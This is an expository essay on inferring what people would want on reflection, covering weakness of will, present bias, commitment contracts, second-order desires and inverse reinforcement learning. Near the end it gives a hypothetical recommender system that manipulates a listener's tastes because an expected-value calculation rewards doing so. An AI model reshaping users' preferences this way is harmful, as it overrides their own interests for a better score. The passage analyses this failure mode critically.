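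An imagined thinker never gets bored, so an extrapolator could in principle run the process for longer than any experiment. That seems harmless when correcting slips. Once the woman with the phone contract has done the sum correctly, repeating it will give the same answer, and she can check that answer herself. Finding better means is similar, because she can judge whether each new idea would make it easier for her mother to reach her than the last one would. She can stop when the likely improvement is no longer worth the trouble.

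Questions about ends have no such test. If she thinks for a week about whether to be reachable, she may decide to switch the phone off at night, and after a year she may decide that this was selfish. The later answer has more thought behind it, but it may also reflect whom she talked to and what she read that year, and different people and books might have confirmed her first decision. Choosing when she has thought enough is therefore partly a value judgement. An extrapolator can at least check how much the answer depends on that choice by having her start from different questions and talk to different people, and seeing whether she keeps reaching the same conclusion. If she doesn't, it would be safer to tell her what she might conclude, and why, than to change her phone settings for her.

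## Correcting for weakness of will

A person can know the facts, think them through, reach a conclusion and then act against it. A man who resolves to stop at two drinks and orders a third does this, and so may a compulsive eater whose craving persists whatever he learns about food. To correct for this weakness of will, an extrapolator raises the person's willpower from *W* to *W*\* and leaves their values, knowledge and thinking unchanged. The man has said what he thinks best, but he also ordered the third drink, so the extrapolator needs some reason to treat the resolution, rather than the order, as what he really wants.

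### Akrasia, changes of mind and broken resolutions

Aristotle gave the classic account of weakness of will in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. His akratic man pursues a pleasure he knows he shouldn't, whereas his self-indulgent man thinks he should pursue it. A contented heavy drinker is therefore not akratic, even if his doctor disapproves. Aristotle also distinguished people who fail to keep to a decision from people who act on impulse before deciding. More self-control would help someone who has decided to go home after two drinks. An impulsive man has no decision to keep to, so working out what he would want also requires imagining that he thinks better.

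Donald Davidson defined the idea more precisely in a 1970 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses. By his definition, a person acts akratically in doing *b* if she does *b* intentionally, believes she could do *a* instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered. Her "better judgement" is only her own view of which act is better, and it may be wrong.

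Some philosophers have denied that anyone acts this way. R. M. Hare argued that a person who sincerely thinks he ought to do something will do it if he can. On his view, the drinker either can't stop or is only repeating other people's views about drink without sharing them. J. L. Austin gave a counterexample in which an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner is cut into one portion per person and he takes two. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or lose control of himself. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is drinking a lot of wine although he has to be up early. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to stop, that he isn't stupid enough to think otherwise, and that he is still drinking. Most of us have known someone like Sam or acted as he does, and it seems more likely that Hare's theory is wrong than that Sam is mistaken about what he thinks.

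Akrasia is also easy to confuse with other ways of not doing what one planned. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday evening, but then stays on the sofa. If she has heard that a storm is coming and now thinks it better to stay in, she has changed her mind. If she still thinks running would be better, she is akratic. She might instead feel tired and persuade herself that a rest would do her more good. She isn't akratic then, because she is acting on her present judgement, but most people would hesitate to call this an ordinary change of mind.

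Richard Holton argued in 1999 that this last case is what people usually mean by weakness of will. In his account, a resolution is an intention that someone forms to resist feelings she expects to have later. The runner made her resolution on Monday because she expected to be tired on Tuesday, so tiredness was a poor reason for dropping it. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that Holton counts only cases in which the person should not have revised the intention, so a runner who drops her resolution because she has broken her leg is not weak-willed.

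Holton later became less sure that he had captured ordinary usage. He and May ran experiments on how people use the phrase "weakness of will" and concluded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, that it covers a loose cluster of cases that no single factor defines. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the central failure and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it.

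Anyone extrapolating a person's preferences doesn't need to settle what to call each failure, but does need to know which one they are correcting. With more self-control, the woman who still thinks running is better would run, but the woman who has talked herself out of it might use that self-control to carry out her new decision to rest. The second woman needs to see that she is making excuses, which is closer to the self-knowledge on Arbital's list.

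Keeping a resolution is not always an improvement either. Holton mentions someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. If he realises after a day that this is silly and carries on anyway, he is acting against his better judgement by keeping his resolution, and more resolve would only make him go without water for longer. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses this possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's own best judgement.

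### Present bias

Davidson's definition doesn't predict when people will give in. One suggestion, from Alfred Mele, is that a reward that seems close can move a person more than the value she puts on it would warrant. Economists have built a model on much the same thought. In the version that Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, set out, a person choosing today values a course of action at

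*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

Here *u*₀ is how good or bad it is for her today, *u*₁ tomorrow, and so on. δ represents ordinary impatience and shrinks these values a little more for each day of delay. β represents present bias and is a number below one that shrinks every value after today by the same factor.

Suppose that β is 0.7 and there is no ordinary impatience, so δ is 1. Going to the gym takes effort that lowers a woman's wellbeing by 6 that day, and it raises her wellbeing by 8 the day after. The day before her visit, she discounts both the effort and the benefit, so going is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and she plans to go. On the day itself she discounts only the benefit, so going is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and she stays at home.

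She learned nothing overnight, and the gym didn't become any harder. With a cost of 6, she plans to go whenever the benefit is above 6, but goes only when 0.7 times the benefit is above 6, which requires a benefit of more than about 8.6. If the benefit is between 6 and about 8.6, she plans to go and then doesn't. No benefit would make her plan to stay at home and then go. For pleasures with a delayed cost, such as cake, the model predicts that people will have more than they planned. These gaps are systematic in the sense defined earlier.

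Ordinary impatience doesn't produce these reversals. Suppose a woman has no present bias (β = 1) but a δ of 0.7, which is absurdly impatient for a single day. On the day, going to the gym is again worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4. The day before, it was worth 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28, so she never planned to go. She consistently cares little about the future, and more self-control would not get her to the gym.

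The model leaves out much of what philosophers mean by akrasia. When the present-biased woman stays at home, she is doing what she values most at that moment, so she isn't acting against her better judgement unless we add that she still believes going would be better. The model doesn't describe Austin's second helping well either, because his reason not to take it was fairness to his colleagues rather than later harm to himself.

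The model also assumes that deciding on Monday to run on Tuesday has no effect on Tuesday's choice, yet people often do things because they said they would. The psychologist George Ainslie, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, explains willpower as a kind of bargaining over time, in which people treat today's choice as evidence of what they will do later. If the woman in the gym example believes that skipping today means she will also skip next week, skipping would lose her a future visit worth 1.4 to her now. Going today is then worth −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.0, so she goes, even though β is still 0.7.

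### Next week's snack

Read and van Leeuwen looked for reversals of this kind among 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack in a week's time and asked which one they would want. The options were apples, bananas and unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars and crisps. A week later they came back with all the snacks and asked again, without mentioning the earlier choice.

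They also varied the time of day. Some people made the first choice just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and the snacks arrived at one of the same two times. This produced four groups of 50:

| When choosing a week ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose fruit ahead | Of these, switched to unhealthy | Of the rest, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
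| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Overall, about half the workers chose fruit for the following week. When the snacks came, roughly seven in ten of those who had chosen fruit took something unhealthy instead, while only one in twenty of the others switched to fruit. The unhealthy share of choices rose from about half to about 83 per cent. If people had merely been unsure what they would want a week later, we would expect more of them to switch to fruit.

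Misjudged hunger explains part of this. People who were hungry when they chose ahead asked for more unhealthy snacks than people who had just eaten, even for delivery at the same time of day, as we would expect from projection bias. But misjudged hunger can't explain the switching in the first and last rows of the table. Those workers were about equally hungry on both occasions and could predict next week's appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, but they are willing to exercise self-control only later.

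A single Mars bar does little harm, and the researchers didn't ask anyone which snack would be better. Some of the workers may have acted against their own better judgment, like Sam with his wine. Others may have sincerely decided, with the Mars bar in front of them, that they would rather have it.

### Paying to tie one's own hands

Gym memberships involve larger sums. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Members on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who signed up for a full year.

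DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanation is overconfidence. A woman whose β is 0.7 but who believes it is 1 expects to go to the gym whenever a visit is worthwhile, so a flat fee looks like a bargain. She also expects to cancel promptly if she stops going, but she puts that off too. Part of her mistake is therefore a false belief about herself, which an extrapolator could correct by showing her how often she went last year. She might then buy the ten-visit pass and go no more often than before.

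If she knows that she is present-biased and wants to go more often, she might instead restrict her future choices. Suppose she signs a contract that fines her 0.5 on any day she stays at home. On the day, going is worth −0.4 and staying at home −0.5, so she goes and never pays the fine. Someone without a self-control problem would gain nothing from such a contract, so economists have taken demand for these contracts as evidence that people prefer their plans to their later temptations.

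Some people want commitment devices, which restrict or penalise their own later choices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. Twenty-eight per cent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers who received the offer, whether or not they opened an account, than in a control group. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman let Philippine smokers deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Eleven per cent signed up, and smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it raised their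 chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

Such contracts can also go wrong. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income clients could open an instalment-savings account and choose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. The average effect on savings was large, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because they set penalties too low to overcome their temptation.

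The gym example shows how someone could do this while trying to be realistic. Suppose the woman knows that she is present-biased but thinks her β is 0.72 when it is really 0.7. She expects going to feel like 0.72 × 8 − 6 = −0.24 on the day, so she chooses a fine of 0.3, thinking it will be enough to make her go. On the day, going feels like 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so she prefers to stay at home and pay. Because of a small error about her own willpower, she misses the gym and loses the money, which leaves her worse off than if she had never tried to control herself.

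A more basic worry is that people may sign these contracts for reasons that have little to do with self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 participants, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym-goers contracts for going more often and, separately, contracts for going less often. Many people took up the contracts for going more, and those contracts increased their exercise. But about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make both attractive. Some people may have valued the contracts roughly at random, and others may have accepted because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

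People who were more present-biased, or who thought they were, were hardly more likely to take the commitment contracts. Demand fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of their present bias, which makes sense if they realised how often they would pay the penalty. In Carrera and colleagues' model of present bias, offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and paying people for each visit would have produced the same average change in exercise more efficiently. So an extrapolator can't treat signing a commitment contract as proof that the signer's considered view favours her plans.

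*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on self-control over phone use. Some participants received temporary incentives to use social media less, and some could set limits on their own future screen time. About 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, according to The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

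The effects of the incentives lasted after the incentives ended, which suggests that using social media is partly a habit. People also used their phones substantially less when they could set limits, though they had already been free to put the phone down. From these and other results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They also found that people were only partly aware of these problems and paid little attention to how their current use would affect their later use. That inattention is closer to ignorance than to weakness of will, so more self-control alone wouldn't remove it.

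In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (2026), the same economists note that social media and smartphones are among the activities over which people most often report self-control problems. The brief uses the 2020 experiment and no new data, so it doesn't show whether the share has changed as the apps have. Carrera and colleagues' warning also applies here, since a person might set a limit out of curiosity or politeness, and the limit could still reduce her use. It is reassuring that people's complaints, like their limits, suggest they want to use the apps less.

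The 31 per cent also depends on assuming that someone with more self-control feels no extra pull towards whatever is immediate. Real people who are good at resisting temptation may be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that many of them have formed habits that keep temptation from arising, and that outside supports can work better than effort at the moment of choice. Edmund Henden adds that many people with addictions already try harder to abstain than most tasks require, so it seems wrong to say that they lack strength of will. For someone like that, *W*\* might have to mean different surroundings, such as a phone that stays in the kitchen overnight, rather than a stronger will.

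### Judging people by their plans

Economists have to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences to count before they can say that self-control problems "cause" 31 per cent of social media use, or that a contract leaves people worse off. Many follow Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who helped to develop the present-bias model, and count long-run preferences. In the model, this means setting β to 1. Going to the gym is then worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the woman who stays at home has made a mistake that leaves her worse off by 2, whatever she thought on the day.

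One argument for this is that she agrees with it on nearly all the other days. She favours going when she thinks about it on Sunday or Monday, and by Wednesday she is sorry she didn't. But on those days she doesn't have to do the exercise. Nine flatmates out of ten may agree that the tenth should do the washing-up, but that wouldn't show that doing it was in his interest.

A better argument is that β depends only on the date. An hour on the treadmill is as unpleasant on Tuesday as the woman expected on Monday. If the effort and the benefit are the same size whenever she considers them, it is hard to see why one should count for more just because it has arrived. This argument works well in this example because we stipulated that she forecasts both correctly.

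Real planners often misjudge how they will feel later. Read and van Leeuwen mention an experiment in which people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. In their own study, among people who were hungry both times, unhealthy choices rose from 78 per cent when they planned ahead to about 92 per cent when the snack arrived. Among people who planned after lunch for a hungry afternoon, they rose from about 55 to about 88 per cent. The gap between plan and choice was more than twice as large when people planned for a hunger they weren't feeling, which suggests how much such errors can matter. An extrapolator who treated every after-lunch plan as the person's true wish would be relying partly on the person's self-control and partly on their failure to imagine being hungry.

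Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, which Infante and colleagues discuss. It follows a person's choices where they agree across situations and leaves the options unranked where they conflict. The woman chooses the gym on Monday and the sofa on Tuesday, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices that someone made while unable to pay attention or carry out her intentions. The gym could then rank above the sofa, but only if the analyst had already decided that she was impaired in one of these ways on Tuesday.

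Infante and colleagues doubt that economists can justify that decision in ordinary cases. They accept that it may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. But they point out that when someone chooses inconsistently between an apple and a Mars bar, we can't infer from the inconsistency which snack is more rational. By contrast, we can say that a household makes a mistake when it picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity, because it surely prefers to pay less. We have no comparable standard for snacks. A parent may be right to limit a two-year-old's chocolate, but the child who wants more isn't making an error of reasoning, because the chocolate really is delicious.

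They illustrate the point with an imaginary man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a canteen, Joe takes whichever is nearer the front, cake or fruit. If SuperReasoner concludes that fruit is better, he has the self-control to take it. But he might know everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit and still find that neither clearly outweighs the other. He would then have no conclusion to apply his self-control to, and might take whichever is nearer the front, as Joe does.

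This suggests asking people what they think at the moment of temptation as well as the day before. Sam says, with the glass in his hand, that it would be best to stop. This agrees with his earlier plan, so someone who helps him stop need not choose between conflicting judgements of his about what is best. If a worker in Amsterdam says, with a Mars bar in his hand, that he has thought about it and life is short, the case for overruling him is much weaker, but the present-bias model does not distinguish between the two men.

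### Wants about wants

Philosophers have offered a different reason for siding with Sam's judgement, which is that he may not want to be moved by his desire for wine. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from desires about which desires to have or act on. He compared two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. The other has no preference about which desire he acts on and follows whichever is stronger.

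Frankfurt distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might wish to feel their craving, in order to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug. So if someone wishes he felt more ambitious, we can't conclude that he wants to work at weekends, because he may only be curious or envious of his colleagues.

Frankfurt's distinction explains why willpower would benefit the unwilling addict. He already wants it, so the extrapolator needn't supply a standard of her own. But Gary Watson soon objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If a man wants to drink and also wants not to have that desire, he has two conflicting desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should outrank the first. He might also have a third desire, to be less hard on himself.

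Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve gives more support to a person's wish about what to want. Fred plans to kill Steve out of a hatred that he himself condemns, and the plan would horrify him if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would refuse to help with a murder in any case, and asks only whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred. Fred also hopes to one day become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. No such beings exist, but Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years even after he learned this.

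The horror is weaker evidence than it seems, because most desires would disappear if we removed the feeling behind them. A father who no longer loved his daughter might be appalled at how much he had spent on her education, but we wouldn't conclude that he never really wanted to pay for it. Unlike the father, who doesn't want to love his daughter less, Fred wants to be rid of his feeling, and he would still want that if he knew more. A wish about one's own desires can therefore at least partly answer Watson's objection, if the wish would persist as the person learned and thought more and the desire it opposes would not.

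Fred might not accept any of this today. Yudkowsky calls the conclusion a medium-distance extrapolation because Fred would need time and argument to see it. Yudkowsky also thinks a friend shouldn't normally extrapolate beyond what the person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend can't claim to speak for him, but doesn't have to get him a weapon either. Yudkowsky would want much more certainty before acting on a distant wish than before holding back because of one, and declining to help with a murder requires little certainty about what Fred would want.

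### Huckleberry Finn

In the cases so far, the reflective judgement has been wiser than the impulse, but sometimes the impulse is wiser. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, and as they near free territory his conscience begins to trouble him. He believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off to do it. But when two men hunting for runaway slaves ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to tell them, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he was too weak to do right.

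Huck's lie is akrasia by Davidson's definition, because he lies intentionally, believes he could tell the truth, and judges that telling it would be better. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the case into philosophy in 1974, read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's principles favour handing Jim over, and he has no argument against doing so, only a feeling he can't overcome. Bennett thought Huck was right to follow the feeling. He concluded that people should sometimes test their principles against their sympathies, but admitted that sympathy can mislead too.

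Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She thinks his time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, with his own hopes and fears, although he never puts this into words. On her view, Huck is therefore responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes betraying him wrong. His considered judgement rests on a few ideas about property that he picked up from the people around him, and leaves out most of what he has learned on the raft. Arpaly concludes that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", and that acting against it can fit the person's other beliefs and desires better than following it would.

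The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the natural reply that someone who ignores his own conclusion has reasoned badly, even if the result happens to be good. That may be a fair criticism of Huck's reasoning, but it gives an extrapolator no reason to enforce his conclusion, because she is asking what Huck would want if he saw things more clearly.

Suppose she gives Huck more willpower and changes nothing else. He then rows back and hands Jim over, which is *C*(*V*, *K*, *T*, *W*\*) in the earlier notation. If she also improves his knowledge and thinking, he presumably sees that no one can own Jim and keeps him safe with a clear conscience. This outcome, *C*(*V*, *K*\*, *T*\*, *W*\*), matches what Huck did when his will was weak, so correcting his willpower alone moves him further from his extrapolated volition.

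Huck is also uncomfortably similar to Fred, because both have a feeling that conflicts with their stated morality and think worse of themselves for it. If Huck's affection for Jim faded, he might be horrified that he had ever helped him. But we expect that with more knowledge and thought, Fred would still wish to be free of hatred, while Huck would no longer be ashamed of helping Jim. That expectation seems right, but we should notice that it comes easily to people who already oppose murder and slavery, especially since experiments suggest that observers tend to find a person's true self in the desires the observers themselves approve of.

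Arpaly gives an example that is harder to judge by our own morals. Emily has always believed that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad as she works, but whenever she reconsiders, she dismisses these feelings and decides she should continue. Her talents lie elsewhere, and she is nothing like the students who thrive around her. One day she quits on impulse, against her better judgement, and can't explain why. A friend who saw only a broken resolution might urge her to be stronger. If she had more willpower and the same beliefs, she would go back to the laboratory, but it would be better for the friend to ask first why she had been so unhappy there.

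## Telling a mistake from a preference in what people do

Emily's friend can ask her why she was unhappy. But an extrapolator that has only a record of what people do, such as what they buy or which streets they walk down, must infer both what they want and where they go wrong. Suppose the record shows that a student left her laboratory and never went back. She may have wanted to leave for years and finally managed it, or she may still want the doctorate and have quit on impulse after a bad week. A helper should wish her luck in the first case and help her return in the second.

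Computer scientists who study this problem use the word "planner" for the knowledge, thinking and willpower that turn a person's values, *V*, into behaviour, so that

behaviour = planner(*V*)

A person's actions depend on their preferences and on their planner, the process that turns preferences into actions, including any mistakes. The extrapolator can see only the actions and has to infer both the preferences and the planner from them. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what the first one is.

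### Opposite goals that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods use machine learning to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They usually assume that people choose what best serves their goals, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what such a method could learn without assuming anything about how rational people are.

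Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon | She always picks what she wants most | Coffee, then tea |
| Tea in the morning, coffee in the afternoon | She always picks what she wants least | Tea, then coffee |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine | Anything |
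| Coffee both times | She wrongly believes that coffee after lunch keeps her awake | Coffee both times, and the facts about her sleep |

All four explanations predict the same drinks, but they imply that the helper should do different things. Watching her for longer would not help, because the explanations fit equally well even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose. Any behaviour is compatible with any goals, because we can always suppose that the person has a planner that ignores her goals and produces that behaviour.

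This could make an attempt to help go very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some set of goals would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Since the woman's behaviour rules out no goals, the helper can't rule out that those are hers.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule would not favor "she likes coffee but has a false belief about sleep" over the stranger explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

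To illustrate their argument, suppose that the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour is 1,000 lines long. Any full explanation contains her goals and her planner, and it might take five more lines to apply the planner to the goals and reproduce her behaviour. So no explanation can be shorter than 995 lines, or adding those five lines would give a program shorter than the shortest one. But we can turn the 1,000-line program into the explanation "she wants whatever she does" by adding a few lines that score each action she takes as 1 and every other action as 0. That explanation is therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The same is true of "she wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always fails", and of the fixed routine.

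The argument also applies to sensible explanations. Suppose we had the best account anyone could give of the woman's real goals and biases. We could reverse all the goals and have the planner reverse them back before it acts. The behaviour would be the same and the program only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she really wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the silly ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong each one is and when it applies. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, as they did over Allais's gambles. The claim about length seems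 plausible, but the case against using simplicity as the only guide doesn't depend on it. Simplicity already fails in that role if it can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation of the woman's behaviour was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the time a program takes to run, as well as its length, makes little difference. Requiring the goals and the planner to be about equally complicated would exclude the three extreme explanations but allow mixtures of them, such as one in which the woman follows a routine in the morning and wants whatever she does in the afternoon.

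Nobody believes that the woman always picks the drink she wants least. She would have to be as good at finding the worst option as a rational person is at finding the best, and we know of no reason why anyone would be like that. But this argument relies on what we already believe about people, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's point. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that we can't get them from observation alone. Appealing to evolution would still require an assumption, that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and people's use of contraception shows that they don't.

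In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting as if he has them. Alice stays in. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could each lead her to do this. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and think from his confident manner that he does have them.

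If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. If the code estimated her chance of winning from the cards and stayed in when the chance was high, she would seem to want money. If it estimated her chance from Bob's behaviour and stayed in when the chance was low, she would seem to want Bob to win. But we would be relying on the programmer's labels, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. In practice, we would watch how Alice played when she knew Bob's cards, or ask her. That would probably work, but only because we assume that her goals stay the same from one hand to the next, that she can recognise a winning hand, and that she tells the truth.

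These assumptions matter even more if the extrapolator can influence the person it is studying. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like the products. Even a small chance that the manufactured wants are genuine may make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose a music service assigns a 95 per cent probability to the theory that a listener's goals are the ones she had before it tried to influence her, and 5 per cent to the theory that whatever it persuades her to want counts too. Playing what she already likes scores 10 on either theory. Persuading her to adore one song on repeat scores 100 if the new want counts and 6 if it doesn't. The expected score for persuading her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7, so the service would change her taste, although it is 95 per cent sure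 that this would leave her worse off.

### What a model of human error can add

One response is to state the assumptions openly and see how far they lead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of people who can be wrong about the world and can give in to temptation. The model considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how often they slip at random. It then works out which of them would be most likely to behave in the way observed:

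P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

The last term is how likely each kind of person seemed before anyone saw the actions. This term contains many of the assumptions, since no actions can raise the probability of a kind of person that the model leaves out.

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a relative of the present-bias model, in which a reward *d* days away might be worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 feels like about $3.44 and the $100 like about $3.23.

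The model then infers preferences from people's walks through a small town. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop just before she gets there. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she began. The model infers that either her actions are very noisy or she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. It also infers that she likes the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows her weakness, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop where Alice stopped.

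In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and reaches the café once, by Beth's longer route. If we assumed that people make only random errors, we would conclude that this person prefers doughnuts and went to the café by mistake. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That is close to even, though it rises if random errors are assumed at the outset to be rarer. Still, the example shows how an extrapolator could reasonably conclude that a person prefers the option she chooses less often.

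The same walk can suggest a gap in knowledge, a lack of self-control or no mistake at all, depending on what else the observer knows. Evans and colleagues asked people who knew nothing about the walker's tastes or beliefs to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's. Some said that Alice hadn't known about the nearer doughnut shop, or that she liked the second shop better. Some thought that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. Both the people and the model rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more likely than temptation. Another group, who had first seen the walker choose the café twice and knew that she had accurate information, favoured temptation.

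Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the two visits to the doughnut shop and the one to the café, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to the model's 59 per cent, but also compatible with people being evenly split. Agreement with human judges shows only that the model shares their assumptions, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods.

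The model also assumes that a person's undiscounted preferences are the real ones, and that the pull of the nearest doughnut is a bias. This is the dispute over long-run preferences again, and the data can't settle it. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic study of how people choose what to learn before a decision, faces a similar question when a hypothetical person's preferences change between learning and deciding. The earlier preferences seem the right ones to judge by if the change comes from giving in to temptation, and the later ones if it comes from illness or having a child. Someone who planned to go out every Friday and now stays in might be a tired parent, or might be unable to stop playing video games. The record of Fridays could be the same in both cases, so an extrapolator would have to learn the cause from another source.

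A system might be able to learn people's typical errors from data, so that nobody has to list them in advance. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* attempts this, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising start. The method begins with a model of someone who is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts the model to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. It assumes either that people are not too far from rational, or that the system can first observe them on tasks where their goals are already known.

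Mistakes are easier to identify when we know what a person is trying to do. A chess beginner who wants to win and gives away her queen for nothing has made a mistake, and a system could learn from thousands of games which mistakes beginners tend to make. But to apply this knowledge to her choice of cake for lunch, it would have to assume that she makes similar mistakes about food. She might overlook long-term consequences in both cases, or she might have considered the consequences of eating the cake and decided that it was worth it. The system couldn't tell which from her chess games.

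According to Infante and colleagues, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin applied the same idea to money, proposing to infer people's beliefs from their bets by assuming that people prefer more money and a better chance of winning. Suppose a man has seen a fair coin land heads three times, and chooses a bet that pays $9 on tails over one that pays $10 on heads. If he cares only about the money, he must think that tails is more likely. We know that it isn't, so we can correct his belief and work out that he would take the $10 bet. This correction is as clear-cut as the one in Fred's case, because we know both the odds and what the man wants. It would be wrong if he simply enjoyed betting on tails.

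### Estimating how much people would drink if they knew better

In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, the economists Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) estimated how many sugary drinks Americans would buy if they understood nutrition as well as dietitians do and had perfect self-control. They needed this estimate to calculate how high a soda tax should be. If people drink too much by their own standards, a tax could offset the harm they do themselves by mistake, which economists call an "internality".

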